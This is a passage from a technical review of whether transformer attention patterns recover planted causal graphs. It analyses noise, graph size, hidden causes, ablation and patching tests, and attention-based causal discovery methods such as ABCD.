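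Attention here shows which positions belong together at each level, rather than giving a parent for each visible token as it did in the earlier tasks. The researchers set the number of layers equal to the number of levels in the tree, so the neat match between layers and levels depends partly on knowing the tree's depth in advance.

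## How do noise and graph size affect recovery?

Noise weakens the link between a parent and its child. In the two-letter example, the child tends to repeat its parent's letter in half of the sequences and to switch in the other half. Suppose the child follows its sequence's rule with probability $a$ and otherwise gets its letter from a fair coin flip, so a smaller $a$ means more noise. The number $L$ from the earlier calculation is then $a$ in repeating sequences and $-a$ in switching ones.

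In this example, reducing the noise improves recovery only up to a point, because less noise also makes more distant positions look like the parent.

### Too little dependence, or too much

The score that drives the first layer's gradient is the average of $L^{d+1}$ for a candidate $d$ steps away in the graph. The parent therefore scores $a^2$, a position three steps away scores $a^4$, and positions at even distances score zero. The gap between the parent's score and the next-highest score is $a^2 - a^4$, which peaks at 0.25 when $a$ is about 0.71.

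| $a$ | Parent's score | Score three steps away | Lead | Training time (fastest = 1) | Sequences needed to see the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.038 | 6.5 | 11,700 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 1.3 | 380 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 140 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 1.1 | 110 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.088 | 2.8 | 220 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.020 | 13 | 930 |

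The time column assumes exact gradients and a row in which only the parent and this rival still have weight. The time the row takes to settle on one of them is then inversely proportional to the lead.

The last column concerns training on a finite sample. A single sequence pushes attention towards the parent or towards the rival only if the two hold different letters, which happens with probability $(1-a^2)/2$. The push is then $+2$ or $-2$, and its average over all sequences is the lead. For this average to be three times its standard error, training needs about

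$$9\left(\frac{2}{a^4(1-a^2)} - 1\right)$$

sequences. By this measure, heavy noise is far more harmful than near-copying. When $a = 0.95$ the parent and its rival rarely differ, but when they do, the evidence strongly favours the parent. When $a = 0.2$ they differ often, and each difference reveals very little. A batch of 1,024 sequences, the size Nichani and colleagues used, would show the lead clearly at $a = 0.5$, whereas at $a = 0.2$ it would take more than eleven such batches.

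Near-copying makes recovery harder only if the graph has an earlier position three steps away, such as a great-grandparent or the parent's sibling. A list of input–output pairs has no such position, so the lead is $a^2$ and less noise always helps.

The theorem of Nichani and colleagues excludes both extremes through its constant $\gamma$. In this example, the minimum for transition probabilities requires $\gamma < 1-a$, which rules out near-copying, and the minimum for the parent's influence requires $\gamma \le \sqrt2\,a$, which rules out very weak dependence. The guaranteed lead of $\gamma^3/(2S)$ is at most 0.006 at $a = 0.2$ and 0.00003 at $a = 0.95$. The true leads are about 7 and 3,000 times larger, so the theorem greatly understates the lead for near-copying.

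At both extremes, a model can miss the true edges without losing much accuracy. Its loss rises by only 0.020 if it ignores the parent at $a = 0.2$, and by 0.021 if it uses the parent's sibling in place of the parent at $a = 0.95$. A loss close to the minimum is therefore weak evidence of a correct graph where the graph is hardest to learn.

### Models that settle for token frequencies

A model can also fail to use a parent that matters more. In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on a two-letter chain with the same transition matrix in every sequence. A 0 changes to a 1 with probability $p$, and a 1 changes to a 0 with probability $q$, so $L = 1-p-q$. The models used weight tying, a common practice in which the same vectors encode input tokens and score output tokens.

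With $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$, training found the right probabilities. With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$, it often ended with a model that ignored the sequence and always predicted a 1 with probability 0.38, the overall frequency of 1s. The researchers prove that such a solution is a local minimum whenever $p+q > 1$, so no small change in the weights lowers the loss. Its loss exceeds the global minimum by exactly the mutual information between parent and child, about 0.047 here.

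The cause is the sign of the dependence, as Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues showed in *Local to Global* (2024). They reduced the model to a number $e$ for the size of the token vectors and a number $w$ for the size of the feed-forward weights. To predict correctly, the model needs

$$e^2\,(1 + 2w|w|) = \log\frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{pq}.$$

The left side measures how much more likely a 1 is after a 1 than after a 0, on the log-odds scale. When $p+q > 1$, the letters tend to alternate and the right side is negative ($-1.39$ in the failed case). The left side can be negative only if $w$ is below about $-0.71$. Near the usual small starting weights, the best solution is $e = 0$, which gives the current token no influence. When $p+q < 1$, the left side already has the right sign, and small starting weights lead to the correct solution.

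A larger starting value for $e$, together with feed-forward weights of opposite signs, solved the problem in the full one-layer model as well. Without weight tying, the bad solution is no longer a local minimum, and models trained this way reached the lowest loss. Models with two or more layers also reached that loss, after a plateau at the loss of the frequency-based prediction. The bad solution is therefore unlikely to be a problem for the two-layer models behind the planted-graph results, although the plateau could still mislead someone who stops training early.

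Reading the graph from attention would fail even in the successful one-layer models, because the next token's parent is the current token, which reaches the output through the residual stream without attention. In the models trained with $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$, the attention layer's contribution was only about 1% of the size of the vector it helped produce.

To make attention necessary, Makkuva and colleagues interleaved two independent chains, so that each token depended only on the token two places before it. Models that could attend to the whole sequence learned only the token frequencies, even with $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.3$, with or without weight tying and at every depth tried. A one-layer model succeeded when its attention was limited to the last 40 tokens, but failed with a limit of 100. Deeper models needed narrower limits. This is probably because attention starts out spread evenly,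 so each extra token within range weakens the parent's signal. Wide attention probably slows learning rather than preventing it, since Rajaraman and colleagues later reached a low loss on related data by training for longer.

### How much evidence one sequence contains

A longer sequence also contains more evidence, but how much more depends on the shape of the graph. If many positions descend from the same few tokens, they repeat much of the same information. Nichani and colleagues account for this with an effective sequence length, which is $T$ divided by the largest number of leaves (positions without children) on any one tree.

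Their proof also uses a finer definition, based on distances:

$$T_{\text{eff}}(\lambda) = \frac{T^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lambda^{d(i,j)}}.$$

Here $d(i,j)$ is the number of steps between positions $i$ and $j$ in the graph, and $\lambda$ is the share of the dependence that remains after each step. In the two-letter example, $\lambda$ equals $a$. Positions on separate trees are infinitely far apart, so they add nothing to the sum. If all positions were independent, the sum and the effective length would both equal $T$.

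The table compares three graphs with 1,023 positions, not counting the separate root at the end of each sequence. In the star, one root is the parent of every other position.

| Graph | By leaves | By distance, $\lambda = 0.5$ | By distance, $\lambda = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1,023 | 341 | 114 |
| Full binary tree | 2.0 | 231 | 16 |
| Star | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

The two definitions lead to opposite conclusions for the binary tree. Half of its positions are leaves, so the leaf count gives an effective length of about 2 regardless of sequence length. The theorem requires a long effective length, so it generally gives no guarantee for such trees. Under the distance-based definition, the effective length grows in proportion to $T$ when $\lambda$ is below about 0.71 and more slowly above that, for example roughly as $T^{0.64}$ at $\lambda = 0.8$. Long binary trees may therefore be learnable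 even though the theorem doesn't cover them.

The failure on the star graph is real, because every child of the root gets its letter from the same row of the transition matrix. If the last token matches the root's letter, the overall letter frequencies already give the right prediction. If it doesn't match, the sequence contains no observations of the row the model needs. Knowing the graph doesn't help in either case, and in a long sequence the early gradient for every candidate parent averages to zero. A graph made of many small stars would avoid this problem because its roots would hold different letters.

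A short effective length also causes an approximation error in the gradient formula that more training sequences can't remove. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T_{\text{eff}}}$. If the unknown constant of proportionality were 1, the error would fall below the parent's lead at an effective length of about 680 for $a = 0.2$, 16 for $a = 0.7$ and 130 for $a = 0.95$.

The theorem's bound on the loss is too weak to be useful at any practical sequence length, even for a chain. With $\gamma = 0.2$, $a = 0.8$ and all hidden constants set to 1, the bound falls below the loss of a model that gives both letters equal odds only when the sequence is longer than about $10^{56}$ positions.

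### How training time grows

Cheng and colleagues give an explicit bound on training time for their method, which trains one head per parent on a mutual-information score. Training is certain to be finished after

$$\frac{4KT^2\log T}{\eta\,\Delta} + \frac{4KT\,I_{\max}\log(I_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon\,\eta\,\Delta}$$

steps. $K$ is the number of parents per child, $\eta$ the learning rate, $I_{\max}$ an upper limit on the estimated scores and $\varepsilon$ the attention error that one is willing to accept. $\Delta$ is the information gap, which plays the same role here as the lead $a^2 - a^4$ does in the two-letter example.

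Part of this growth occurs because Cheng and colleagues divide their objective by $KT$, which makes every gradient smaller by that factor. A learning rate $KT$ times larger would cancel this effect. The rest comes from the longest rows, where the parent starts with a weight of about $1/T$ and its score rises slowly.

The number of steps needed can be calculated exactly if the parent leads every other candidate by the same $\Delta$ and the steps are small. In units of $KT/\eta$ steps, reaching a weight of 0.9 on the parent takes about $36/\Delta$ with 20 candidates, $120/\Delta$ with 100 and $1{,}025/\Delta$ with 1,000. The time for one row is therefore nearly proportional to the number of candidates when there are many. With 100 candidates, Cheng and colleagues' bound for a single row is about 16 times higher than the exact solution.

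In their experiments, the number of steps grew linearly with both $T^2\log T$ and $1/\Delta$, as in the bound. They varied the length without changing the gap by joining copies of a small graph end to end, and varied the gap by changing the transition probabilities on a fixed 10-position graph. The close fit supports the overall form of the bound, but it is weaker evidence for the $\log T$ factor because $\log T$ changes slowly. Muşat and colleagues found quadratic growth for induction heads, which suggests that training on a prediction loss slows down in a similar way.

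Cheng and colleagues then compared versions of their score on sequences of 100 positions. The chi-squared version had the largest gap and converged fastest, while the KL version had the smallest gap and converged slowest. But the chi-squared version lacks even the KL version's partial guarantee of finding the true parents.

These runs show how the method performs with more positions, but not how it performs on larger graphs in general. In a joined graph, no parent is more than nine positions before its child, and the gap stays the same by design. Because the gap is a minimum over all rows, a larger graph with a more varied structure would usually have a smaller gap, and its training time would then grow faster than $T^2\log T$.

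### Positions, token types and parents

"Size" can mean the number of positions $T$, token types $S$ or parents $K$, and each affects a different resource requirement.

More positions mean more candidates to rule out. The causal mask leaves open 210 entries of the position block for 20 positions, 5,050 for 100 and 500,500 for 1,000. With a finite training set, having more candidates also makes it more likely that a wrong one will score highest by chance, though the number of sequences needed to prevent this typically grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

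More token types mainly make the transition matrix harder to estimate. In the random 20-position graphs of Nichani and colleagues, a sequence has about nine edges, so it provides about three observations per row of the matrix with three token types and would provide fewer than one with ten. The model could still learn the graph, because all training sequences share it, but knowing the graph would improve each prediction less.

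Extra token types do not make the parent harder to identify. Suppose there are $S$ token types, or letters, and each sequence has its own random one-to-one rule that maps each parent letter to a child letter. Each child follows the rule with probability $a$ and is otherwise uniformly random. For a given child, the parent then scores $(S-1)a^2$ and a sibling scores $(S-1)a^4$, so the parent's lead is $S-1$ times what it is with two letters. The gradient also contains a factor of $1/S$, so going from two letters to ten makes the lead grow only 1.8 times as fast early in training.

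Adding parents increases the data needed the most, because the transition table has $S^K$ rows. If the table changes with every sequence, each sequence must be long enough to contain repeated combinations of parent tokens. If the table is fixed, the model can learn from repeats across the whole training set. The bound of Cheng and colleagues grows only linearly with $K$, but it assumes accurate scores and excludes the data needed to estimate them. Halving the information gap typically quadruples that amount of data.

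### The largest graphs tested

No published experiment seems to test systematically how noise, the amount of training data and graph size affect the recovery of an arbitrary planted graph from the attention of a transformer trained on next-token prediction. The largest tests differ in the planted structure and the training task.

| Planted structure | Training objective | Largest size |
|---|---|---|
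| Random tree, fixed for all sequences (Nichani and colleagues) | Next-token loss | 20 positions |
| Random tree, inferred from examples (Wei and colleagues) | Next-token loss | 10 positions |
| One lag per sequence (D'Angelo and colleagues) | Next-token loss | 128 positions |
| Joined copies of a small graph (Cheng and colleagues) | Mutual-information score | 100 positions |
| Time series (Wang and colleagues) | Squared forecast error | 100 variables |

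The 128-position sequences are long, but their graphs are simple because a single number determines every edge. The time-series experiments varied the noise type and the number of variables, but they used gradients rather than attention to recover the graph. The small-dataset runs of Yüksel and colleagues provide the closest evidence on finite training data.

The 20-position experiments also used a favourable amount of noise. In a rough calculation that treats all letters as equally common, the random matrices of Nichani and colleagues have the same average dependence as $a = 0.71$ when there are ten letters and $a = 0.88$ when there are three. The parent's lead in the two-letter example peaks at almost exactly $a = 0.71$. The high attention on true parents in those experiments therefore provides little evidence about graphs with much weaker dependence.

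A systematic test would take little compute at this scale. Based on the two-letter example, recovery after a fixed amount of training should be best when $a$ is around 0.7 to 0.8 on graphs that contain positions three steps apart. It should get worse as $a$ moves away from that range in either direction, and with little training data it should fall much more sharply on the noisy side.

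## Does an attention edge mean a cause, and does the model use it?

An arrow from position 2 to position 4 in a readout could mean two things, and either can be true without the other. The first is that, in the data, changing the token at position 2 would change the probabilities at position 4. The second is that the model's prediction depends on position 4 attending to position 2.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, call these two kinds of causality behind-data and within-model. They argue that planted-graph experiments do not separate the two, because the attention patterns match the true process by design. They describe those experiments too narrowly, covering only tokens that depend on a token a fixed distance back, but their point also applies to arbitrary trees.

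### Why the parent is the best predictor in planted data

The arrows in the task of Nichani and colleagues are causal in the ordinary sense. If an arrow runs from position 2 to position 4, changing the token at position 2 before generating position 4 changes which row of the transition matrix the token at position 4 is sampled from.

A predictor can find these arrows because they all run forward and every token that influences another is visible. A link between positions 2 and 4, for example, can only point to 4. The transition matrix is hidden, but the theory accounts for this with information measured separately for each matrix. In a tree, the parent is then the best single predictor among the earlier tokens.

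This can fail without the second feature. Suppose a hidden letter is A or B with equal probability, and positions 1 and 2 each copy it with probability 0.9 and otherwise take the other letter. The two positions agree 82% of the time. Using position 1 to predict position 2 lowers a model's loss from 0.69 to 0.47, so training rewards attention to position 1 even though overwriting position 1 would have no effect on position 2.

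A process with no hidden letter can generate the same distribution of data. If position 1 is a fair coin flip and position 2 copies it with probability 0.82, each pair of letters has the same probability as in the process with the hidden letter. No readout from a transformer trained on this data can show which process generated it, whether the readout uses attention, gradients or anything else.

A hidden cause can also make a position share more information with a non-parent than with its real parent. Suppose position 1 copies a hidden letter with probability 0.95 and position 2 is an independent coin flip. Position 3 copies the hidden letter with probability 0.7 and position 2 with probability 0.3. Position 3 then agrees with position 1 in 81.5% of sequences but with position 2, its visible parent, in only 65%. A readout that keeps the candidate with the most mutual information would give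 the false arrow 1→3 and miss 2→3, the only true one. The theorem behind the gradient readout excludes such cases by assumption.

### Masked tokens give no direction

Some transformers instead learn to predict masked tokens from the tokens on both sides, so a child can be as useful as a parent. Two parents of the same child can also help predict each other. For example, if the parents are independent coin flips and the child is 1 exactly when they differ, the child and one parent determine the other parent, although neither parent influences the other.

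Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*, worked out exactly what one attention layer learns in a case like this. A Potts model, which comes from statistical physics, describes a sequence by interactions between pairs of positions. In their version, the probability of token $\alpha$ at position $i$, given all the others, is

$$P(s_i = \alpha \mid \text{rest}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_j J_{ij}\, U_{\alpha s_j}\Big),$$

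where $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the interaction between positions $i$ and $j$, $U$ scores how well two tokens go together, and $\beta$ sets the overall strength.

They compared this with factored attention, in which the attention weights depend only on positions and the values only on tokens. Such a layer computes the same formula, with its attention weights in place of $\beta J$ and its value matrix in place of $U$. Masked training then has the same loss as pseudo-likelihood, an established method for fitting Potts models. The method's estimates converge to the true parameters as the amount of data grows. However, softmax weights are non-negative and sum to 1 in every row, so an exact match requires all interactions to have the same sign and every row of $J$ to have the same total.

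Rende and colleagues tested this on 3,000 sequences with 20 positions and 20 token types. The factored layer reached the lowest possible loss and recovered $J$. An ordinary one-layer transformer recovered $J$ only partly and did not reach that loss. Three ordinary layers predicted better than one, but their attention no longer gave a readable map.

The recovered map has no arrows because $J$ is symmetric, but it can still separate direct from indirect links. In a chain 1→2→3, for example, positions 1 and 3 are correlated but do not interact directly. The reversed chain and a graph in which position 2 is the parent of both others can produce the same distribution, so masked training cannot distinguish the three graphs, however much data it uses.

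### Attention when the causes are hidden states

In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state can change at each step and emits a visible token. The tokens depend on one another only through the states, so the correct graph over the visible tokens has no arrows.

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Mess3, a family of such models with three hidden states and three tokens. At each step the process moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and otherwise stays where it is. Each state emits its preferred token with probability $\alpha$.

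In a one-layer transformer trained with $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, attention to a token $n$ steps back was roughly proportional to $(1-3x)^n$, almost regardless of which tokens were present, so the weights one, two and three steps back were in the ratio of roughly 0.55 to 0.30 to 0.17. In most rows, the previous token got the largest weight of any earlier position, so the usual readout would produce a chain in which every arrow is false.

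The decay factor $1-3x$ is the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix between hidden states, and it sets how fast an old token loses its value as evidence about the present state. Someone who knew that the data came from Mess3 could recover $x = 0.15$ from the ratio of neighbouring weights.

Piotrowski and colleagues explain the pattern by what one attention layer can compute. The layer starts from the long-run probabilities of the states and adds a separate correction for each token:

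$$P(S_d) + \sum_{s \le d} \big[P(S_d \mid z_s) - P(S_d)\big],$$

where $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$ and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. Exact Bayesian updating is not a sum of this kind, and the feed-forward layer afterwards turns the result into something close to the exact answer. The formula matched the vectors after attention well for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually less well outside that range.

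When $x$ exceeds 1/3, the eigenvalue is negative, and a token's evidence changes sign with each step back. Attention weights are never negative, so a single head cannot subtract, and single-head models did worse on this data. The two-head model reached the predicted solution, with one head covering the even distances, the other covering the odd ones, and their value vectors pointing in opposite directions. Two heads with clearly different patterns therefore do not necessarily mean that a token has two parents in the causal graph.

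The hidden states appear in the model's vectors. A belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* that a linear projection of the final residual stream reproduces the belief states of Mess3, including their fractal arrangement. A readout for data with hidden causes should therefore use these vectors as well as the attention weights.

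### A common cause in shuffled order

Mohammadpour and Franke studied a common cause that is sometimes visible. Their sequences consist of groups of three tokens, a parent and its two children, in random order, so a token's position doesn't indicate whether it is the parent. Each token stands for plus or minus. A child has the same sign as its parent with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three alphabets the group uses.

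Each of the 45 trained models had two layers, one head per layer and only 4,051 parameters. In every model, only one attention layer was useful, and its attention pattern depended only on position. At the second token of a group, this layer roughly averaged the two tokens seen so far, so its attention did not distinguish a parent from a sibling.

The difference between them was in the token embeddings. After attention, one direction in the residual stream encoded whether the evidence about an unseen parent pointed to plus, to minus or to neither. The final layer normalization then strengthened the prediction when two children agreed. With a copying probability of 0.8, one plus child makes a plus parent 80% likely, and two make it 94% likely. The models came close to these values, but they strengthened the prediction too little for pairs of children whose parent they had never had to predict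 in training.

Mohammadpour and Franke then added multiples of the belief direction to the residual stream. If the model uses this direction to represent the parent's value, its predictions for the parent and the unseen sibling should shift together. When each child matches its parent with probability 0.8, an 80% chance of a plus parent implies a 68% chance of a plus sibling. The predictions followed this relation closely, so the models use a representation of the common cause, even though no attention edge corresponds to it.

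Even so, the data don't establish that the parent is a cause, because a chain from one child through the parent to the other child would produce the same joint distribution over the three tokens. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge that the parent's exact causal role can't be recovered in their setup.

### Testing whether the model relies on an edge

Adding a vector to the residual stream is an intervention on the model, and two related interventions are common. Ablation removes a component, for example by setting a head's output to zero or to its average, and measures how much worse the predictions get. Activation patching runs the model on a base input and a donor input, copies an internal vector from the donor run into the base run, and measures how far the base run's output moves towards the donor's.

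We can test whether a prediction depends on a single edge by redirecting the attention. In the hand-built two-layer model, given the sequence A B B C A B, position 5 normally attends to its parent, position 3, and copies a B. If we redirect it to position 4, it copies a C, and the second layer no longer counts position 5 as a match for the final B. With $\beta_2 = 5$, the probability of C rises from 0.48 to 0.90 and the probability of A falls from 0.48 to 0.01, so this prediction depends on the edge.

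A large attention weight doesn't guarantee an effect on the model's output. The start symbol in Guo and colleagues' experiment, for instance, drew heavy attention but had a small value vector. Conversely, if two heads copy the same parent, removing one may do little harm even though the model needs the parent's token.

Mohammadpour and Franke used patching to find out which attention layer mattered. Their base and donor inputs differed in the last token. With $\ell$ for the vector of output scores, they measured

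$$R = \frac{\langle \ell_{\text{patch}} - \ell_{\text{base}},\; \ell_{\text{donor}} - \ell_{\text{base}} \rangle}{\lVert \ell_{\text{donor}} - \ell_{\text{base}} \rVert^2},$$

which is 0 if the patch has no effect in the donor's direction and 1 if it restores the whole difference. The layer with the more concentrated attention was the first in 31 models and the second in 14. Patching it alone restored as much as patching both layers, and patching the other layer restored almost nothing. The skip connection, which carries a position's vector past the attention layer, restored 0.469 on its own. It and the concentrated layer together accounted for the whole difference.

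The patching identifies the working layer, but it doesn't test an edge between two tokens. The inputs differed only in the last token and the attention pattern depended only on position, so the patched output could differ only through that token's attention to itself. The regression on the residual stream is better evidence for a link between tokens, because the earlier token's contribution was essentially zero before the working layer and about equal to the current token's afterwards.

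Most graph-recovery papers lack a direct test of this kind. Nichani and colleagues report no ablation or patching in their main text. Such tests are hardly necessary for their reduced model, where a parent's token can reach the second layer at the child's position only through the first-layer head. In their full disentangled models, all the other weights are small, which is good indirect evidence. The lack of a direct test matters more for their standard transformer, for which they show an average attention pattern.

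Cheng and colleagues' model outputs its own attention, so there is no token prediction for an edge to affect. Wang and colleagues shifted the inputs and measured the change in the forecast, which tests whether the model uses an input but not how that input reaches the forecast. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* comes closest to testing whether the model uses an edge, because it changes TabPFN's attention scores, although these changes mostly boosted groups of variables rather than single edges.

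### Graphs from independence tests on attention

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, propose a different readout, which they call ABCD (attention-based causal discovery). They assume that each sequence has its own causal graph and that the last attention layer behaves like a linear causal model. In such a model, each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent noise:

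$$X = GX + \Lambda U, \qquad\text{so}\qquad X = (I-G)^{-1}\Lambda U.$$

$G$ holds the strengths of the direct edges, $U$ is the noise and $\Lambda$ scales it. An attention layer multiplies its value vectors by the attention pattern $A$, so Rohekar and colleagues match $A$ with $(I-G)^{-1}\Lambda$ and the value vectors with $U$. Under this interpretation, an attention weight is a total effect, summed over every path between two tokens, so a large weight does not necessarily mean that a direct edge connects them.

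The method has three steps:

1. Compute $AA^\top$ from the last layer's attention and convert it to correlations.
2. Test whether each pair of tokens is still correlated when other tokens are held fixed, and delete the edge if it isn't.
3. Orient the remaining edges as far as the tests allow. The result is a partial ancestral graph, which leaves uncertain directions open and can represent hidden common causes.

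For a chain 1→2→3 with both strengths equal to 0.5, the matching attention row for position 3 is 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57. Position 1 gets some attention, but its correlation with position 3 vanishes when position 2 is held fixed, so the method correctly deletes the edge 1→3.

Rohekar and colleagues' method would fail badly on the first-layer head of a planted-graph model. In the six-position example, positions 2 and 3 both put all their attention on position 1, so their rows are identical and the method treats them as perfectly correlated. The rows of position 2 and its child, position 4, don't overlap, so their correlation is zero and the method misses the true edge between them. This doesn't refute the method, which they intended for the last layer. But it shows that "attention encodes the causal graph" has incompatible meanings in the two lines of work, referring to direct edges in the planted-graph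 work and total effects in theirs.

Rohekar and colleagues state a theorem that the true graph is among those their method does not rule out, provided that the independence tests are sound and each output vector uniquely represents its token. Their derivation also assumes that the value vectors at different positions are uncorrelated. They justify this with the central limit theorem, which is unconvincing because that theorem concerns the shape of a distribution, and two positions holding the same word may well have similar value vectors.

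They used the method to find small sets of words that explain a classifier's prediction on a film review, but did not test it on known graphs. For 60-token reviews, the sets averaged 3.5 tokens, compared with 6.4 and 13.1 for two methods that use attention weights directly. The search accepts a set only if removing it changes the prediction, so these words do affect the model's output. The smaller sets suggest that the graph is useful for finding such words, but they don't show that its edges represent causes in the data.

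### Othello and chess

*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to models that predict the next move in Othello and chess. The models had trained on real games, and the researchers tested them on random sequences of legal moves. The adapted version first divides each attention row by the position's weight on itself. This doesn't affect the method's tests, because rescaling a row doesn't change its correlations.

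The researchers gave each graph a confidence score, based on how clearly the tests separated dependent from independent pairs. Models were more likely to produce a legal move when the score was high. In Othello, a score based only on pairwise correlations differed significantly between legal and illegal moves only at a sequence length of 20 moves. With all the independence tests included, the difference was significant for lengths from 15 to 22, so the tests add information that pairwise correlations lack.

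In an ablation, the model produced more legal moves when the last-layer heads with the lowest confidence scores were removed than when those with the highest were. This is evidence that high-scoring heads matter, but the ablation tested whole heads rather than individual edges. Heads with sharply focused attention might get high scores and also be important for unrelated reasons. Repeating the ablation with heads ranked by sharpness alone would help rule this out.

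The largest gap is again the lack of a comparison with true graphs. The paper illustrates the recovered graphs with one opening from each game. In the Othello example, move 2 is possible only because move 0 flipped a particular disc, and the graph has an arrow from move 0 to move 2. A program could use the rules to derive such dependencies for thousands of games, then calculate an F1 score for the method's graphs against them. The confidence score can't replace this test because it measures how graph-like the attention is, not how correct the graph is.

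### What the readout adds to the data

For planted sequences, one could skip the transformer and run the special case of the Chow-Liu algorithm described earlier. It also identifies the roots, which attention readouts handle poorly.

An analyst who doesn't know the matrices cannot run this algorithm directly, because each sequence has a new matrix and contains only one pair of letters for any two positions. But the gradient formula suggests a substitute. In the two-letter example, code the letters as $+1$ and $-1$ and average

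$$s_j \, s_i \, s_T \, s_{T+1}$$

over the training sequences. For two positions $d$ steps apart, this average is the mean of $L^{d+1}$, exactly the score that drives the first layer's gradient. By the earlier estimate for $a = 0.7$, about 140 sequences would be enough to show the parent's lead, so a few lines of code could find the graph without training anything. For fixed graphs with several parents, hill climbing and A* search were already as accurate as the attention-based method.

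Reading attention also doesn't solve the problem of hidden causes. A model trained only on observed sequences has no information about interventions beyond what those sequences and the analyst's assumptions supply. Inferring causes from its attention requires the same assumptions about order and hidden variables as inferring them from mutual information, plus the assumption that training succeeded.

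The readout is more useful for studying the model itself. Mutual information can show that position 2 is informative about position 4, but only the model's weights and activations can show whether the model uses that information. A trained model can also help when each input has a new graph and little data. In the shared-tree task of Wei and colleagues, the model has learned the transition matrix from millions of earlier tokens, so it can infer a good deal about a new tree from ten short examples. An analyst with only those ten examples would have to estimate the matrix and the tree together.
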